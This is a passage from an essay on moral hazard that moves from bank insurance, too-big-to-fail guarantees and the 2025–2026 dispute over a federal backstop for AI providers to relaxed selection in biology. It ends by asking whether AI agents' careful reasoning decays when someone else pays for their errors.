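In *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?*, Ben-David and Palvia found that distressed US banks reduced both their borrowing and their observable risk in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, even though banks close to failure should be the most tempted to gamble because their owners have little left to lose. The paper lists regulation, managers' incentives and charter value (what owners expect to earn from staying in business) among the things that can counteract moral hazard.

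The earlier example shows how charter value and capital rules can discourage gambling. Suppose the bank has a charter value of 30 dollars, meaning that staying in business is worth an extra 30 dollars to the owners, which they lose if the bank fails. The safe plan is then worth 35 dollars to them and the gamble 17.50 + 15 = 32.50, so they choose the safe plan. Any charter value above 25 dollars is enough. Capital rules make owners risk more of their own money. If the bank had no charter value but owed only 65 dollars, the safe plan would give the owners 35 dollars and the gamble an average of 32.50. They would prefer the gamble only if the bank owed more than 70 dollars.

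Supervisors can also monitor and discipline banks when insured depositors have stopped doing so. They can inspect records that depositors never see and order a bank to raise capital. But they too can miss a risk, or see it and not act. The insured state banks of the 1910s had minimum capital and reserve requirements, but these often proved too low to keep the banks solvent.

### Proposals to raise US coverage in 2026

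The federal deposit insurance limit was still $250,000 in early September 2026 (Wack, 2026, *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?*). The main proposal to raise it is the U.S. Senate's *Main Street Depositor Protection Act* (2026), introduced on March 25. The bill would have the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the federal insurance fund, set additional coverage of up to $5 million (Kovaleski, *Sens. Hagerty, Alsobrooks introduce bill to expand deposit insurance coverage*). The additional coverage would apply only to accounts that pay no interest, which businesses often use for payroll, and only at eligible banks and credit unions. An initial version proposed $20 million, later revised to $10 million, according to American Banker's *House gives deposit insurance reform another try*.

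If Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were typical, the owners of such accounts do little to discipline banks until it is too late, so insuring them might prevent runs while weakening discipline only modestly. The bill's pricing is more worrying. According to ICBA (2026), a lobby group for community banks, banks with assets of $10 billion or less would be exempt for ten years from higher premiums to fund the extra coverage. In Merton's terms, the bill would give these banks a more valuable put option without charging them more for it. *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the FDIC separately proposed in June to cut the price of deposit insurance, citing the health of its fund.

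Wack reports that a group of community banks plans to offer private insurance for deposits above $250,000 instead of waiting for Congress to raise the federal limit, although skeptics point to the spotty history of such efforts. A law passed in July also made it easier for community banks to use networks that split large deposits among several banks (Ludwig, 2026, *Congress has leveled the deposit playing field for community banks*).

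### Whether insurance made bankers incoherent

An owner who takes the gamble in the example has consistent preferences. The owner prefers an average of 17.50 dollars to a certain 5 dollars, and no trader could use that preference as a money pump. The gamble is bad for the insurer and wasteful overall, but the owner is responding competently to the terms on offer.

Deposit insurance also leaves much of the penalty for incoherence in place, because it protects depositors rather than owners. Suppose a bank with 100 dollars in assets and 95 in deposits had the ticket agent's circular preferences. Each cycle of trades would cost the bank 3 dollars, so two cycles would wipe out the owners' 5 dollars, and the insurer would pay only for losses beyond those 5 dollars. A payment company that refunds every swap, by contrast, covers the owner's losses from the first dollar.

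The behavior of the state-insured banks mostly fits this account. Their capital and cash fell most where the crop boom offered the most to gain. If insurance had simply made bankers worse at their jobs, the declines should have been similar everywhere. Solvent banks also left when they recognized that membership had become a bad deal.

Some of the bankers may still have been careless or mistaken. Examiners blamed mismanagement for more of the suspensions in insured states, and a banker who lent heavily against wheat land in 1918 may have believed that prices would stay high. His balance sheet would look the same if he had been deliberately gambling with the insurer's money. Either kind of banker could attract deposits during the boom and would have taken customers from a cautious uninsured rival nearby.

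## Too-big-to-fail guarantees and dominant AI providers

Any large depositor at Silicon Valley Bank who counted on the government to cover uninsured deposits was relying on an implicit guarantee, a rescue that nobody had promised. Unlike deposit insurance, an implicit guarantee has no written limit, no fund to pay claims and no premium. Nobody can sue to enforce it, and it makes borrowing cheaper only while lenders believe in it.

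No insurance fund covers the lenders or customers of AI companies, so any such protection they have is probably implicit. Whether they have any is disputed, and the history of banking offers ways to judge.

### Continental Illinois

The phrase "too big to fail" became common after the rescue of Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest US bank, in 1984. Continental's lending to businesses had grown from about $5 billion in 1976 to more than $14 billion in 1981, according to the FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*. It had also bought $1 billion of loans, many of them nearly worthless, from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982. Continental had few ordinary savers and depended on large short-term deposits that it had to keep renewing. When rumors of bankruptcy spread in May 1984, overseas depositors withdrew their money, and within days Continental had to borrow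 $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve.

At the time, deposit insurance covered up to $100,000 per depositor. Regulators feared that the run would spread to other banks, so the FDIC promised to protect all of Continental's depositors and other general creditors, whatever the amount. In July it agreed to take over $4.5 billion of bad loans and put in $1 billion of capital. The plan removed the top managers and the board, and shareholders lost nearly everything.

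Continental is not a good example of lenders growing careless because they expected a rescue. Its lenders missed the danger at first, and the rating agency Fitch still gave the bank its top grade four months before Penn Square failed. But after that failure, lenders demanded higher interest rates and eventually withdrew their money.

Lenders came to expect rescues afterward, when C. T. Conover, the official who supervised national banks, admitted to Congress that regulators then had no way to manage the failure of the largest banks. Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* recounts that many commentators took this to cover the 11 largest. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied to Conover that there was now a new kind of bank, called too big to fail. Lenders didn't need a promise from Conover, because regulators with no alternative to a rescue would probably carry out another one.

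### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai had already described a similar expectation among state-owned firms in socialist economies, notably in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). A firm's budget constraint is hard if it must live on what it earns, and soft if someone, usually the state, keeps covering its losses through subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. Managers who expect this support have less reason to control costs and more reason to cultivate the officials who grant it.

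Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 that a soft budget constraint can arise without a generous state. A funder that cares only about money may still put more into a bad project, because the first investment is already gone and finishing the project costs less than abandoning it.

Suppose the collapse of an AI provider would cost the economy 50 billion dollars and a rescue would cost 20 billion. A careful provider has a 2% chance of failing and a reckless one has a 10% chance, and the provider will be reckless only if it expects a rescue. Once the provider is failing, a rescue saves 30 billion. The provider can predict that the government will step in, so it is reckless, and the expected cost is 10% of 20 billion, or 2 billion. If the government could bind itself never to help, the provider would be careful and the expected cost would be 2% of 50 billion, or 1 billion. Without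 such a commitment, the government will want to rescue the provider once it is failing, even though a policy of refusing has a lower expected cost.

### Measuring a guarantee that nobody wrote down

Credit ratings offer one way to measure an implicit guarantee. Fitch used to rate a bank's own financial strength separately from the chance that a government or parent company would support it. Ueda and Weder di Mauro (2012), in *Quantifying Structural Subsidy Values for Systemically Important Financial Institutions*, used these ratings for 895 banks to estimate how much expected government support raised a bank's overall rating. In major countries the average increase was 1.8 to 3.4 notches at the end of 2007 and 2.5 to 4.2 notches at the end of 2009. They estimated that this lowered a bank's interest rate by about 0.6 percentage points in 2007 and 0.8 in 2009, which would save a bank with 100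 billion dollars of debt about 600 million and 800 million dollars a year.

Rating agencies' mistakes matter less here than they seem to, because a bank borrows more cheaply if lenders rely on its rating, even if the rating is wrong. Dean Baker and Travis McArthur had estimated a lower range, 0.09 to 0.49 percentage points, by comparing the borrowing costs of large and small US banks before and after the 2008 rescues. Ueda and Weder di Mauro point out that this method measures only the change in the subsidy and misses any support lenders already expected before the crisis.

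The other way is to work backward from market prices. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of becoming insolvent within a year and, without a rescue, its lenders would then lose half their money. Lenders who care only about average returns will want 1 percentage point of extra interest if they expect no rescue. If they are 95% sure of one, they will want only 0.05 points. At 87% they will want 0.13 points, which is 160% more than at 95%, even though they still think a rescue is very likely.

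In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025), Berndt, Duffie and Zhu did this calculation much more carefully for the largest US banks. After controlling for insolvency risk, they found that these banks' wholesale borrowing costs were roughly 170% higher after the 2008 crisis than before it. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Still too big to fail?* (2025), market prices before the crisis implied about a 5% chance that the government would let such a bank's creditors take losses. That chance then rose to around 10% and eventually to as much as 20%, though the model still puts the chance of a rescue at roughly 87% on average.

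The two studies differ on the immediate aftermath of the crisis, when rating agencies expected more support than before and market prices implied less. The later decline is consistent with the reforms of 2010, which set up a procedure for making creditors rather than taxpayers bear the losses of a failing bank. But Duffie himself cautions in EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?* that nobody knows whether governments will have the resolve to use such procedures on a bank of that size.

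Lenders do not seem to expect a rescue for AI companies, at least at the edge of the industry. Bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing infrastructure for AI, yielded close to 15% at one point in October 2026, according to Eastmoney's *新云厂商将迎倒闭潮？* (2026). If safe bonds paid 4% and lenders expected to lose half their money in a default, the other 11 percentage points would imply a 22% annual chance of default without a rescue. This estimate is too high because lenders also want compensation for bearing risk, but lenders confident of a rescue would not ask for anything like 15%. The yield is weak evidence about OpenAI or Google, whose failure would affect far more people.

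### The dispute over a federal backstop for OpenAI

At a *Wall Street Journal* conference on November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the possibility of an explicit guarantee. She suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", as Tangermann reports in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. According to Storyboard18, Friar explained that a federal guarantee could lower OpenAI's borrowing costs and let it take on more debt against its equity. Economists have measured the same benefit in banks.

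Friar withdrew the remark that night. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quotes the new statement, which said that OpenAI "is not seeking a government backstop" for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point." The next day David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one company failed, others would take its place. Hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) cites unnamed officials who said the idea was not under consideration.

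OpenAI did want other kinds of help, and proposed in a policy document that AI data centers be eligible for US manufacturing incentives (Tom's Hardware, 2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the White House about tax incentives and loan guarantees in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In January, she accused OpenAI of "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to let the public pay for its failures (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Her letter groups tax incentives and loan guarantees together, but the two affect a company's incentives differently. A loan guarantee pays out only if the company fails, while a tax credit for building a data center is worth the same either way.

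Officials have mostly kept to the same position since. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI labs, though he was referring to responsibility for harm rather than for debts (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, 2026). In October, he dismissed the idea of "systemic" risks from the AI boom (Ruberry, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*, 2026). When asked about the double-digit yields, he called firms like CoreWeave a small part of the sector.

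Public ownership has been better received. In June, President Trump spoke of making AI companies "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, 2026). In July, Altman reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give the government 5% of their equity (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A stake would give taxpayers a share of the profits, but it would also give the government something to lose if the company failed, as governments had with the state-owned firms Kornai studied.

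Opponents of an AI bailout want politicians to commit now to opposing one. Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to reject a bailout under any circumstances, and Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges policymakers to prepare to resist demands for one. Their concern grew in November, when Trump intervened to restore Jensen Huang as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Robert Reich, a former labor secretary, and Senator Bernie Sanders warned that a taxpayer bailout might follow, according to Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026). Nvidia's shares soared, but a rescue, as the term is used here, moves a loss onto someone else, and restoring a chief executive does not do that.

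These refusals are easy to make while no large provider is failing. They make a later rescue more politically damaging, but widespread outrage over Continental's rescue did not stop governments from rescuing banks in 2008.

### Would a government rescue an AI provider?

Companies have borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars to build AI infrastructure. This debt threatens the wider economy mainly if an AI company's failure would also bring down its lenders, and the government could then rescue the lenders and let the AI company go bankrupt. Size alone is also a poor predictor of government support. Ueda and Weder di Mauro compared banks within each country and, in most countries, found no significant relationship between a bank's size and its expected support.

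The number of people and firms that depend on a provider and how quickly they could switch matter more. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can open a rival's app the same evening. A retailer that has built its ordering system around one model has to test a replacement first, and a replacement shopping agent may need to register with card networks and get past merchants' fraud filters. Suppose 100,000 firms would each lose $20,000 a day without the service, or $2 billion a day in total. The $50 billion collapse in the earlier example would then equal 25 days of disruption. If switching took a week, the collapse would cost $14 billion, less than the $20 billion rescue, and the government could refuse to help without regretting it.

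This is why Sacks's remark about rivals is the best argument against expecting a rescue. Rivals would need enough computing power to serve the failed company's customers, but they could rent its data centers. The argument is much weaker if lenders abandon the whole industry at once, because the rivals may then be short of money too.

AI providers would also probably fail more slowly than banks. Depositors could empty Continental or Silicon Valley Bank in days, whereas bondholders usually have to wait until their bonds come due. A provider that can no longer borrow may have months of cash left. US bankruptcy law also lets an ordinary company keep operating while it settles with its creditors, and several large airlines have kept flying during bankruptcy. A provider would still need cash for electricity and staff in the meantime. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, private lenders would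 not provide enough, so the Treasury did.

The strongest arguments for a rescue are political and military. Friar said that the US government viewed AI as a national strategic asset, and in 1971 Congress rescued the military contractor Lockheed by guaranteeing $250 million of its loans. But the armed forces need only a working model, and the government could pay to keep it running without repaying OpenAI's lenders.

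It is also unclear who would carry out a rescue. The FDIC had a fund and the legal power to keep a bank open if the bank was essential to its community. No agency has similar powers over AI companies, so Congress would probably have to approve the money, unless officials stretched an existing program, as they did in 2008 when they helped carmakers with a fund meant for financial institutions. A bailout of one provider while its rivals are healthy therefore looks unlikely, though emergency support to keep services running during an industry-wide collapse seems more plausible.

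### What a rescue would save

"Bailout" can mean rescuing the creditors, the shareholders or the running service. Past governments have combined these in different ways:

| Case | Creditors | Shareholders | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | Protected | Lost nearly everything | Continued |
| Largest US banks, 2008 | Protected | Diluted, but kept their shares | Continued |
| General Motors, 2009 | Bondholders took large losses | Lost nearly everything | Continued |
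| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Took large losses | Lost everything | Closed or sold in parts |

The R Street Institute, a think tank, accordingly describes Continental's rescue as a bailout of the bank's creditors.

Suppose an AI provider's shopping agent has the same circular preferences as the ticket agent, and the provider has never bothered to fix them. The provider owes 60 billion dollars, but its business would sell for only 40 billion, so the government has to add 20 billion to rescue the creditors. The government could do that and still switch the agent off. But the damage starts before the rescue, because lenders who expect it stop checking whether the product works and let the provider borrow at low interest rates to grow. A more careful rival that pays the full rate then has to charge its customers more.

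Rescuing the shareholders would cost more than 20 billion, since they get nothing until the creditors have been paid. It would also leave control with the people who neglected the agent. The government might be able to rescue the service just by lending enough to keep the servers on until someone buys the business for 40 billion. The agent would then resume swapping tickets in a circle the next morning, even though the creditors would lose 20 billion and the shareholders everything.

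The agent might survive even if nobody rescues its provider. A trader who goes broke has to stop trading, but a bankruptcy court can sell a model, and the buyer may keep running it unchanged. The provider's failure may also be unrelated to the agent. Buyers and merchants bear most of the cost of agents' mistakes, so a provider is more likely to fail because it borrowed too much for data centers. An implicit guarantee would then mostly protect providers from the consequences of reckless borrowing. It would affect whether agents choose coherently only indirectly, because lenders and customers would no longer have a reason to scrutinize the provider.

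A government that rescues the service can still insist on repairs, and a single developer can make them by updating every copy of the agent. But officials would have to know about the fault, and while negotiating over billions in debt they may not think to test an agent for circular preferences. They would also have to demand the repairs while the company needed their money. In 1982, by one account in the FDIC's history, regulators advised Continental's directors to change the bank's management and lending policy. The directors refused, warning that the changes would destroy the bank and that the regulators would be blamed. Two years later the bank needed public money to survive, and the regulators replaced the directors.

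## Relaxed selection in biology

Biologists can study protection that has lasted thousands or millions of years, and they can breed insects with and without protection and compare the descendants. Bank rescues and deposit insurance go back little more than a century, and the rules and the banks kept changing during that time.

Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *Relaxed selection in the wild*, stress that relaxed selection weakens or removes only one of the pressures on a trait. They treat these pressures as arrows of different lengths and directions that add up to a net push. The remaining pressures may still favor keeping the trait, or they may favor shrinking it or putting it to a new use. Biologists can often predict which way a trait will evolve when a strong new pressure appears, but when a strong pressure disappears, they can't predict much until they know which others remain.

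### What decides the fate of an unused trait

A trait that loses one use is likely to last if it has others. One species of bushcricket reproduces without mating and no longer needs to hear a partner's song. Its ears have shrunk but still work, perhaps because hearing helps it avoid bats. Tammar wallabies that no longer face most of their predators can keep their defensive behavior as long as one predator remains.

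If a trait has no remaining use, its fate depends largely on its maintenance cost, which is the burden it places on its bearer even when it brings no benefit. Some mosquitoes resist insecticide because they make an altered version of an enzyme that their nerves need. The insecticide cannot disable the altered enzyme, but the enzyme also does its normal job less well. Resistant mosquitoes tend to be smaller, to survive the winter less often and to be eaten by predators more often. They have these disadvantages everywhere, but the benefit of resistance outweighs them only where insecticide is sprayed. The computation an AI agent uses to check an answer is a maintenance cost in the same sense.

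Other disadvantages of a trait arise only in the new environment. Sticklebacks that moved from the sea into lakes met fewer predatory fish, so their bony armor became less useful. Growing the armor also slows a fish's growth in fresh water but not in salt water, possibly because fresh water contains less of the material needed to build it. A biologist who had measured the armor's effect on growth only in the sea would have expected the armor to last longer than it did.

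The disadvantage of maintaining a trait can shrink as the trait gets older. In one New England population of potato beetles, a harmful effect of pesticide resistance weakened between 1999 and 2005, apparently because other genetic changes compensated for it. A trait whose disadvantage has shrunk in this way can persist long after it stops being useful.

One gene often affects several traits. A useless trait may persist because its genes also support a useful one, although Lahti and colleagues knew of no direct demonstration of this in a wild population. Shared genes can also speed up the loss of a trait, as they probably did in cavefish.

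Even a trait that doesn't reduce fitness and has no such links will decay through chance mutation, but slowly. Trembling aspens can spread by sending up new shoots from their roots, and a clone that does so for centuries has little need for working pollen. A comparison of clones of different ages suggested that their sexual fitness falls by 0.01% to 0.1% a year. At that rate, sexual fitness would take hundreds or thousands of years to halve.

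An unused trait should therefore decay quickly if it lowers fitness and slowly if it is merely useless. Lahti and colleagues could not test this prediction properly, because few researchers had measured how much such traits lower fitness in wild populations. But most studies that specifically looked for selection against an unused trait had found it.

### Cavefish eyes

The Mexican tetra, a small fish, lives both in surface streams and in dark caves. The surface fish have eyes, while the cave fish start to grow eyes as embryos and then lose them.

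Darwin attributed the blindness of cave animals to disuse. In the modern version of this idea, mutations that damage sight accumulate in the dark because selection no longer removes them. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* points out, however, that mutation alone would take a very long time to make a whole population blind, and that many blind populations receive immigrants, which should keep reintroducing genes for sight. Random fluctuations in small populations could speed up the process, but cavefish seem to have had little time. Several studies cited in *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles* date their arrival in the caves to the Late Pleistocene, which began about 130,000 years ago.

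There is good evidence that selection also worked against the eyes. In 2007, Meredith Protas and colleagues compared the parts of the genome that affect eyes and pigment. According to *Parallel reduction in expression, but no loss of functional constraint*, the cave versions of the eye regions were consistently associated with smaller eyes, while the effects of the pigment regions were less consistent. If chance alone had been responsible, some cave versions of the eye regions should have made the eyes larger. An earlier study of a small crustacean compared adults that had found mates with adults that had not, and found that selection favored smaller eyes in caves and larger eyes in springs.

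It is less clear why eyes would be a disadvantage in the dark. One possible reason is that maintaining them takes energy, which the fish's metabolism seems adapted to save. But according to *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, few studies have checked whether food is scarce in these caves, and Breder, who probably observed the fish there more than anyone else, doubted that it was.

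Another possible cause of eye loss is a link to other senses. Cavefish embryos have more of a developmental signal that produces extra taste buds and also kills lens cells. If taste helps the fish find food in the dark, selection for taste could eliminate the eyes even if having eyes did the fish no harm. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* likewise links eye loss to a useful behavior and the sense organs it depends on.

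Passive decay has probably contributed too. A search of 47 cavefish genomes found 512 genes with apparently broken versions that surface fish lack, with vision genes overrepresented. *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves* (Rétaux and Casane, 2013) concludes that chance and selection acted together. Biologists could not have told from the blindness alone whether chance or selection was responsible.

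### Ground squirrels without snakes

California ground squirrels that live among rattlesnakes recognize and harass the snakes, for instance by throwing sand, and their bodies resist the venom. Squirrels in the Lake Tahoe basin have lived without predatory snakes for an estimated 70,000 years. They still recognize rattlesnakes and throw sand at them, but they have lost nearly all their resistance to the venom. This may be worse than losing both defenses, because a squirrel that approaches a snake to harass it risks a bite it can no longer survive.

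*The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) reports that squirrels in various populations have kept their antisnake behavior to some degree for 70,000 to 300,000 years. Some are cautious around sticks that look like snakes. The review suggests that behavior often persists because an animal shows it only when something triggers it. Throwing sand at snakes uses no energy where there are no snakes, whereas the body usually has to maintain a physical defense all the time. Behavior may also persist because the nerve circuits behind it serve other purposes. The review adds that nobody has yet tested quantitatively whether behavior generally outlasts physical traits.

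Arctic ground squirrels have lived without snakes for about 3 million years, and they have lost both defenses. They inspect a rattlesnake in a relaxed posture, apparently without recognizing it as a predator. *Evolutionary Dissipation of an Antisnake System* (Goldthwaite, Coss and Owings, 1990) compared Arctic squirrels born in the laboratory with California squirrels that had never met a snake, so experience with snakes could not explain the results. Because the Arctic squirrel is a different species in a much colder place, differences other than the absence of snakes may have contributed, and the two cases may not be early and late stages of one process.

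An ability can also survive while the conditions for using it become less common. Village weaverbirds in Africa reject the eggs that cuckoos lay in their nests. They can spot these eggs because each female's own eggs have a distinctive, consistent color. People took some of these birds to islands without the cuckoos, where the egg colors became less consistent. The island birds can still recognize a foreign egg that stands out, but foreign eggs now stand out less often.

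Some losses involve no genetic change. Moose that grow up without predators are less watchful, but mothers that lose calves to returning wolves quickly become more watchful. Like the credit card holders who became more careful after paying a fee, these moose can recover within a lifetime. A population that has lost its genetic resistance to venom can regain it only through new mutations or immigrants that still have it.

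### How protection hides decay

A simple model shows how a population can deteriorate without visible decline. It describes an organism with only one copy of each gene, such as a bacterium. In each generation, mutation turns a fraction *u* of the working copies of a gene into a harmful version. Carriers of the harmful version leave a fraction *s* fewer offspring than non-carriers.

Let *q* be the share of the population that carries the harmful version. When *q* is small, mutation adds about *u* to it each generation and selection removes about *sq*. The share stops changing when these two amounts are equal, which gives *q* = *u*/*s*.

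Suppose *u* is 0.00001 and *s* is 0.1, so the harmful version settles at a frequency of 0.0001. If protection then reduces *s* to 0.001, for example because keepers feed animals that would otherwise have starved, the frequency slowly rises to 0.01.

| | Cost to a carrier (*s*) | Frequency (*q*) | Average loss (*sq*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before protection | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| After long protection | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
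| Just after protection ends | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The average loss is the same in the first two rows because protection makes carriers 100 times as common but cuts each carrier's loss to a hundredth. Someone who tracked only survival and reproduction would conclude that protection had done no harm. If protection then ends, as it does when keepers release captive-bred animals, the average loss is 100 times what it would have been without protection.

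A loss of 0.001 is still small, but an organism has many genes. If 1,000 genes behave like this one and their effects multiply, the population loses about 1% of its offspring before and during protection, and about 63% just after protection ends.

The harm builds up slowly. The frequency in the example is only about 0.0003 after 20 generations of protection and 0.001 after 100, and it takes about 1,000 generations to get most of the way to 0.01. It falls much faster once protection ends, returning to 0.0002 in about 44 generations. The population can recover if it survives that long, but only because many carriers die or fail to breed.

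These numbers assume that maintaining the working gene does not lower its carriers' fitness. If it instead lowers fitness by 0.002, that outweighs the gene's benefit of 0.001 under protection, so the broken version has the advantage and spreads to nearly everyone. When protection ends, the average loss is close to 0.1, about 100 times as large as in the last row of the table.

### Beetles raised with and without their parents

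Pascoal, Shimadzu and colleagues tested this idea with burying beetles in Cambridge in *Parental care results in a greater mutation load* (2023). A pair of beetles strips the body of a mouse or small bird, rolls it into a ball and buries it as a nest for their larvae. After the larvae hatch, the parents feed and defend them. Larvae can survive without this care in the laboratory, so researchers can remove it.

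The researchers interbred wild beetles from four woodlands and divided the offspring into four populations. In two, parents stayed with their young. In the other two, the researchers removed the parents about 53 hours after pairing, after the nest was finished but before the larvae hatched. They repeated this for 20 generations, then gave every population one generation with full care so that differences in recent upbringing would not distort the results.

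Next they founded new family lines and mated brothers with sisters in half of them, for up to eight generations. In the other half, they mated unrelated beetles as a comparison. Parents could care for their larvae in only half of the lines of each kind. The inbreeding was meant to expose harmful versions of genes, which often have no visible effect because beetles have two copies of each gene and a working copy can hide a harmful one. If a harmful version has a frequency of 1%, only one in 10,000 offspring of unrelated parents inherits two copies of it, compared with about one in 390 offspring of a brother and sister.

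All the inbred lines eventually died out, while the others were still breeding when the experiment ended. When the larvae received no care, inbred lines from the protected populations died out sooner than those from unprotected populations, reaching 50% extinction one generation earlier. When the larvae received care, the researchers found no difference between the two groups.

Pascoal and colleagues infer that care allowed mildly harmful genes to persist in the protected populations and made up for the damage those genes did. A population that relies on care for long enough would then come to need it, which could explain why species that evolve parental care seldom lose it. The geneticist James Crow made a similar argument in 1966 about improved living conditions in human societies, concluding that "there is no turning back." This seems too strong given the arithmetic above, since a population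 that survives the end of protection can slowly lose the harmful genes.

But twenty generations is too short a time for many new mutations to build up. The researchers presume that the harmful genes were already present in the wild beetles and that selection removed them from the populations without care. Most larvae of wild-caught beetles receive care, so the "protected" beetles were living much as their ancestors had, while conditions had changed for the beetles without care. The experiment is therefore better evidence that hardship removes hidden genetic faults than that protection creates them.

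The unprotected beetles might also have done better without care because they had adapted to its absence. Bladon, Pascoal and colleagues (2023), in *The evolutionary demise of a social interaction*, describe such changes in the same populations, including larger larval jaws and parents that finished the nest sooner. But such adaptation should also have helped the lines that were not inbred, and the researchers found no significant difference in those lines. That result is somewhat imprecise, so adaptation may still explain part of the gap.

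Removing the parents made life harder for the larvae but relaxed selection on parental care, because no parent could provide it. When the researchers let parents in these populations stay again after 42 generations, fathers left the nest sooner than fathers in the other populations, but mothers did not leave significantly sooner. A few generations later, the larvae also begged less. Evidently, different parts of the same unused skill decay at different speeds.

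### The heat-stress experiment

If protection makes a population generally fragile, the protected beetles should also cope badly with other hardships. Bladon, Pascoal and Kilner (2024) tested this after 45 generations in *Can recent evolutionary history promote resilience to environmental change?* They kept young adults at 22, 25 or 28 °C for the two weeks when the beetles mature sexually, then let the survivors breed.

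Of the protected beetles, 94% survived, compared with 87% of those from the populations without care. The two groups did not differ detectably in how many eggs they laid or how many hatched. The researchers therefore rejected the hypothesis that a greater load of harmful genes had made the protected beetles less able to withstand heat.

The researchers did not conclude that protection had made the beetles tougher. The unprotected beetles died more often even at 22 °C, and heat did not significantly widen the gap, so they may have just been more likely to die at that age. The experiment had two pairs of populations, with one protected and one unprotected population in each pair, and heat reduced survival in only one of the pairs. Chance differences between the founding beetles seemed to matter more than 45 generations with or without care.

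The results of the two experiments can be reconciled. The heat study did not inbreed the beetles, so working copies would have masked many harmful genes. In the earlier experiment, too, past protection made no detectable difference unless the beetles were inbred. Also, a gene that harms a larva without parents need not harm an adult in the heat. Together, the results suggest that long protection leaves a population vulnerable mainly to the loss of that protection.

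### Vitamin C and the need for fruit

Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans, monkeys and apes cannot, because their gene for the last step in making it is broken. The human copy has lost large sections and contains disabling mutations. In *A degenerative process underlying hierarchic transitions in evolution*, Deacon (2022) attributes this to relaxed selection and argues that the loss then changed what selection favored.

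In Deacon's account, the ancestors of monkeys and apes began to eat fruit regularly at least 35 million years ago. Fruit supplied them with vitamin C, so animals with a broken gene for making the vitamin did as well as any others, and broken versions spread. Once no animal had a working copy, they all needed vitamin C from their diet, a dependence Deacon compares to an addiction. Selection then favored traits that helped them get fruit. These probably included color vision that distinguished ripe fruit from unripe, the ability to climb to the ends of branches, a taste for sweet and slightly acidic food, and liver enzymes that handled sugar and the alcohol in overripe fruit.

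This is redirected selection in biology. Protection weakened selection on one gene and strengthened it on many others that kept the protection available. Selection in the refunded ticket market similarly favored the agent that was good at claiming refunds. But that agent profited as soon as refunds began, whereas the animals in Deacon's account came under pressure to obtain vitamin C only after they had lost the ability to make it. Fruit trees also often gain from the arrangement because animals spread their seeds, while whoever pays the refunds only loses.

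The later part of Deacon's account is hard to test. Good color vision and a taste for sugar also help an animal get calories, so selection might have favored them even if the gene had never broken. Wild primates seem to get far more vitamin C than they are likely to need. *The Genetics of Vitamin C Loss in Vertebrates* gives daily intakes of 20 to 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for gorillas and 106 for spider monkeys, compared with a recommended intake of about 1 for adult humans. If their ancestors ate similarly, an animal slightly worse at finding fruit would rarely have run short of vitamin C, so selection for the ability to get it would have been weak.

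The date of the loss also suggests that the food that first made the gene unnecessary may not have been fruit. The 2025 review *Vitamin C* puts the loss at 61 million years ago, in a common ancestor of monkeys, apes and tarsiers. Tarsiers eat insects and other small animals rather than fruit. Insects can also supply vitamin C, which they get from plants, according to *Evolution of alternative biosynthetic pathways for vitamin C following plastid acquisition*.

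*Glut-1 explains the evolutionary advantage of the loss of endogenous vitamin C-synthesis* raises the broader objection that many more animals have diets rich in vitamin C than have lost the gene for making it. If diet makes the loss harmless, it should happen eventually, though not immediately. In standard theory, harmless broken versions of a gene replace the working one about as often as mutation produces them in a single copy. At a rate of 0.00001 per generation, that is about once in 100,000 generations, a short time in the history of mammals. So most of the species that kept the gene probably still benefit from it at times.

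Perhaps our ancestors lost the gene because losing it was an advantage. The enzyme produces hydrogen peroxide, which cells have to neutralize. Losing the gene may also have protected against parasites. In an experiment described in Earth.com's *Scientists finally learned why human bodies stopped making vitamin C*, researchers deleted the gene in mice, fed them little vitamin C and exposed them to parasitic worms. These mice resisted the symptoms and passed no worm eggs, while mice with the enzyme passed many eggs and mostly died. If something similar happened in early primates, selection would have actively removed the gene. Their descendants would still have needed vitamin C from food, so Deacon could be right about what selection favored afterward even if he is wrong about why the gene broke.

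## Whether careful decision-making decays in AI agents when errors cost nothing

Animals tend to lose an unused trait quickly if it takes a lot of resources to maintain. Careful decision-making takes resources in AI agents too. Language models usually solve hard problems more reliably when they write out their reasoning, and the agent's operator pays for every token, the small chunk of text that models read and write. If someone else covers the agent's errors, the operator gains less from that reasoning but still pays for it. Whether agents then become less careful depends on whether anything like natural selection acts on them, and on who does the selecting.

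### Prompts, models and the people who copy them

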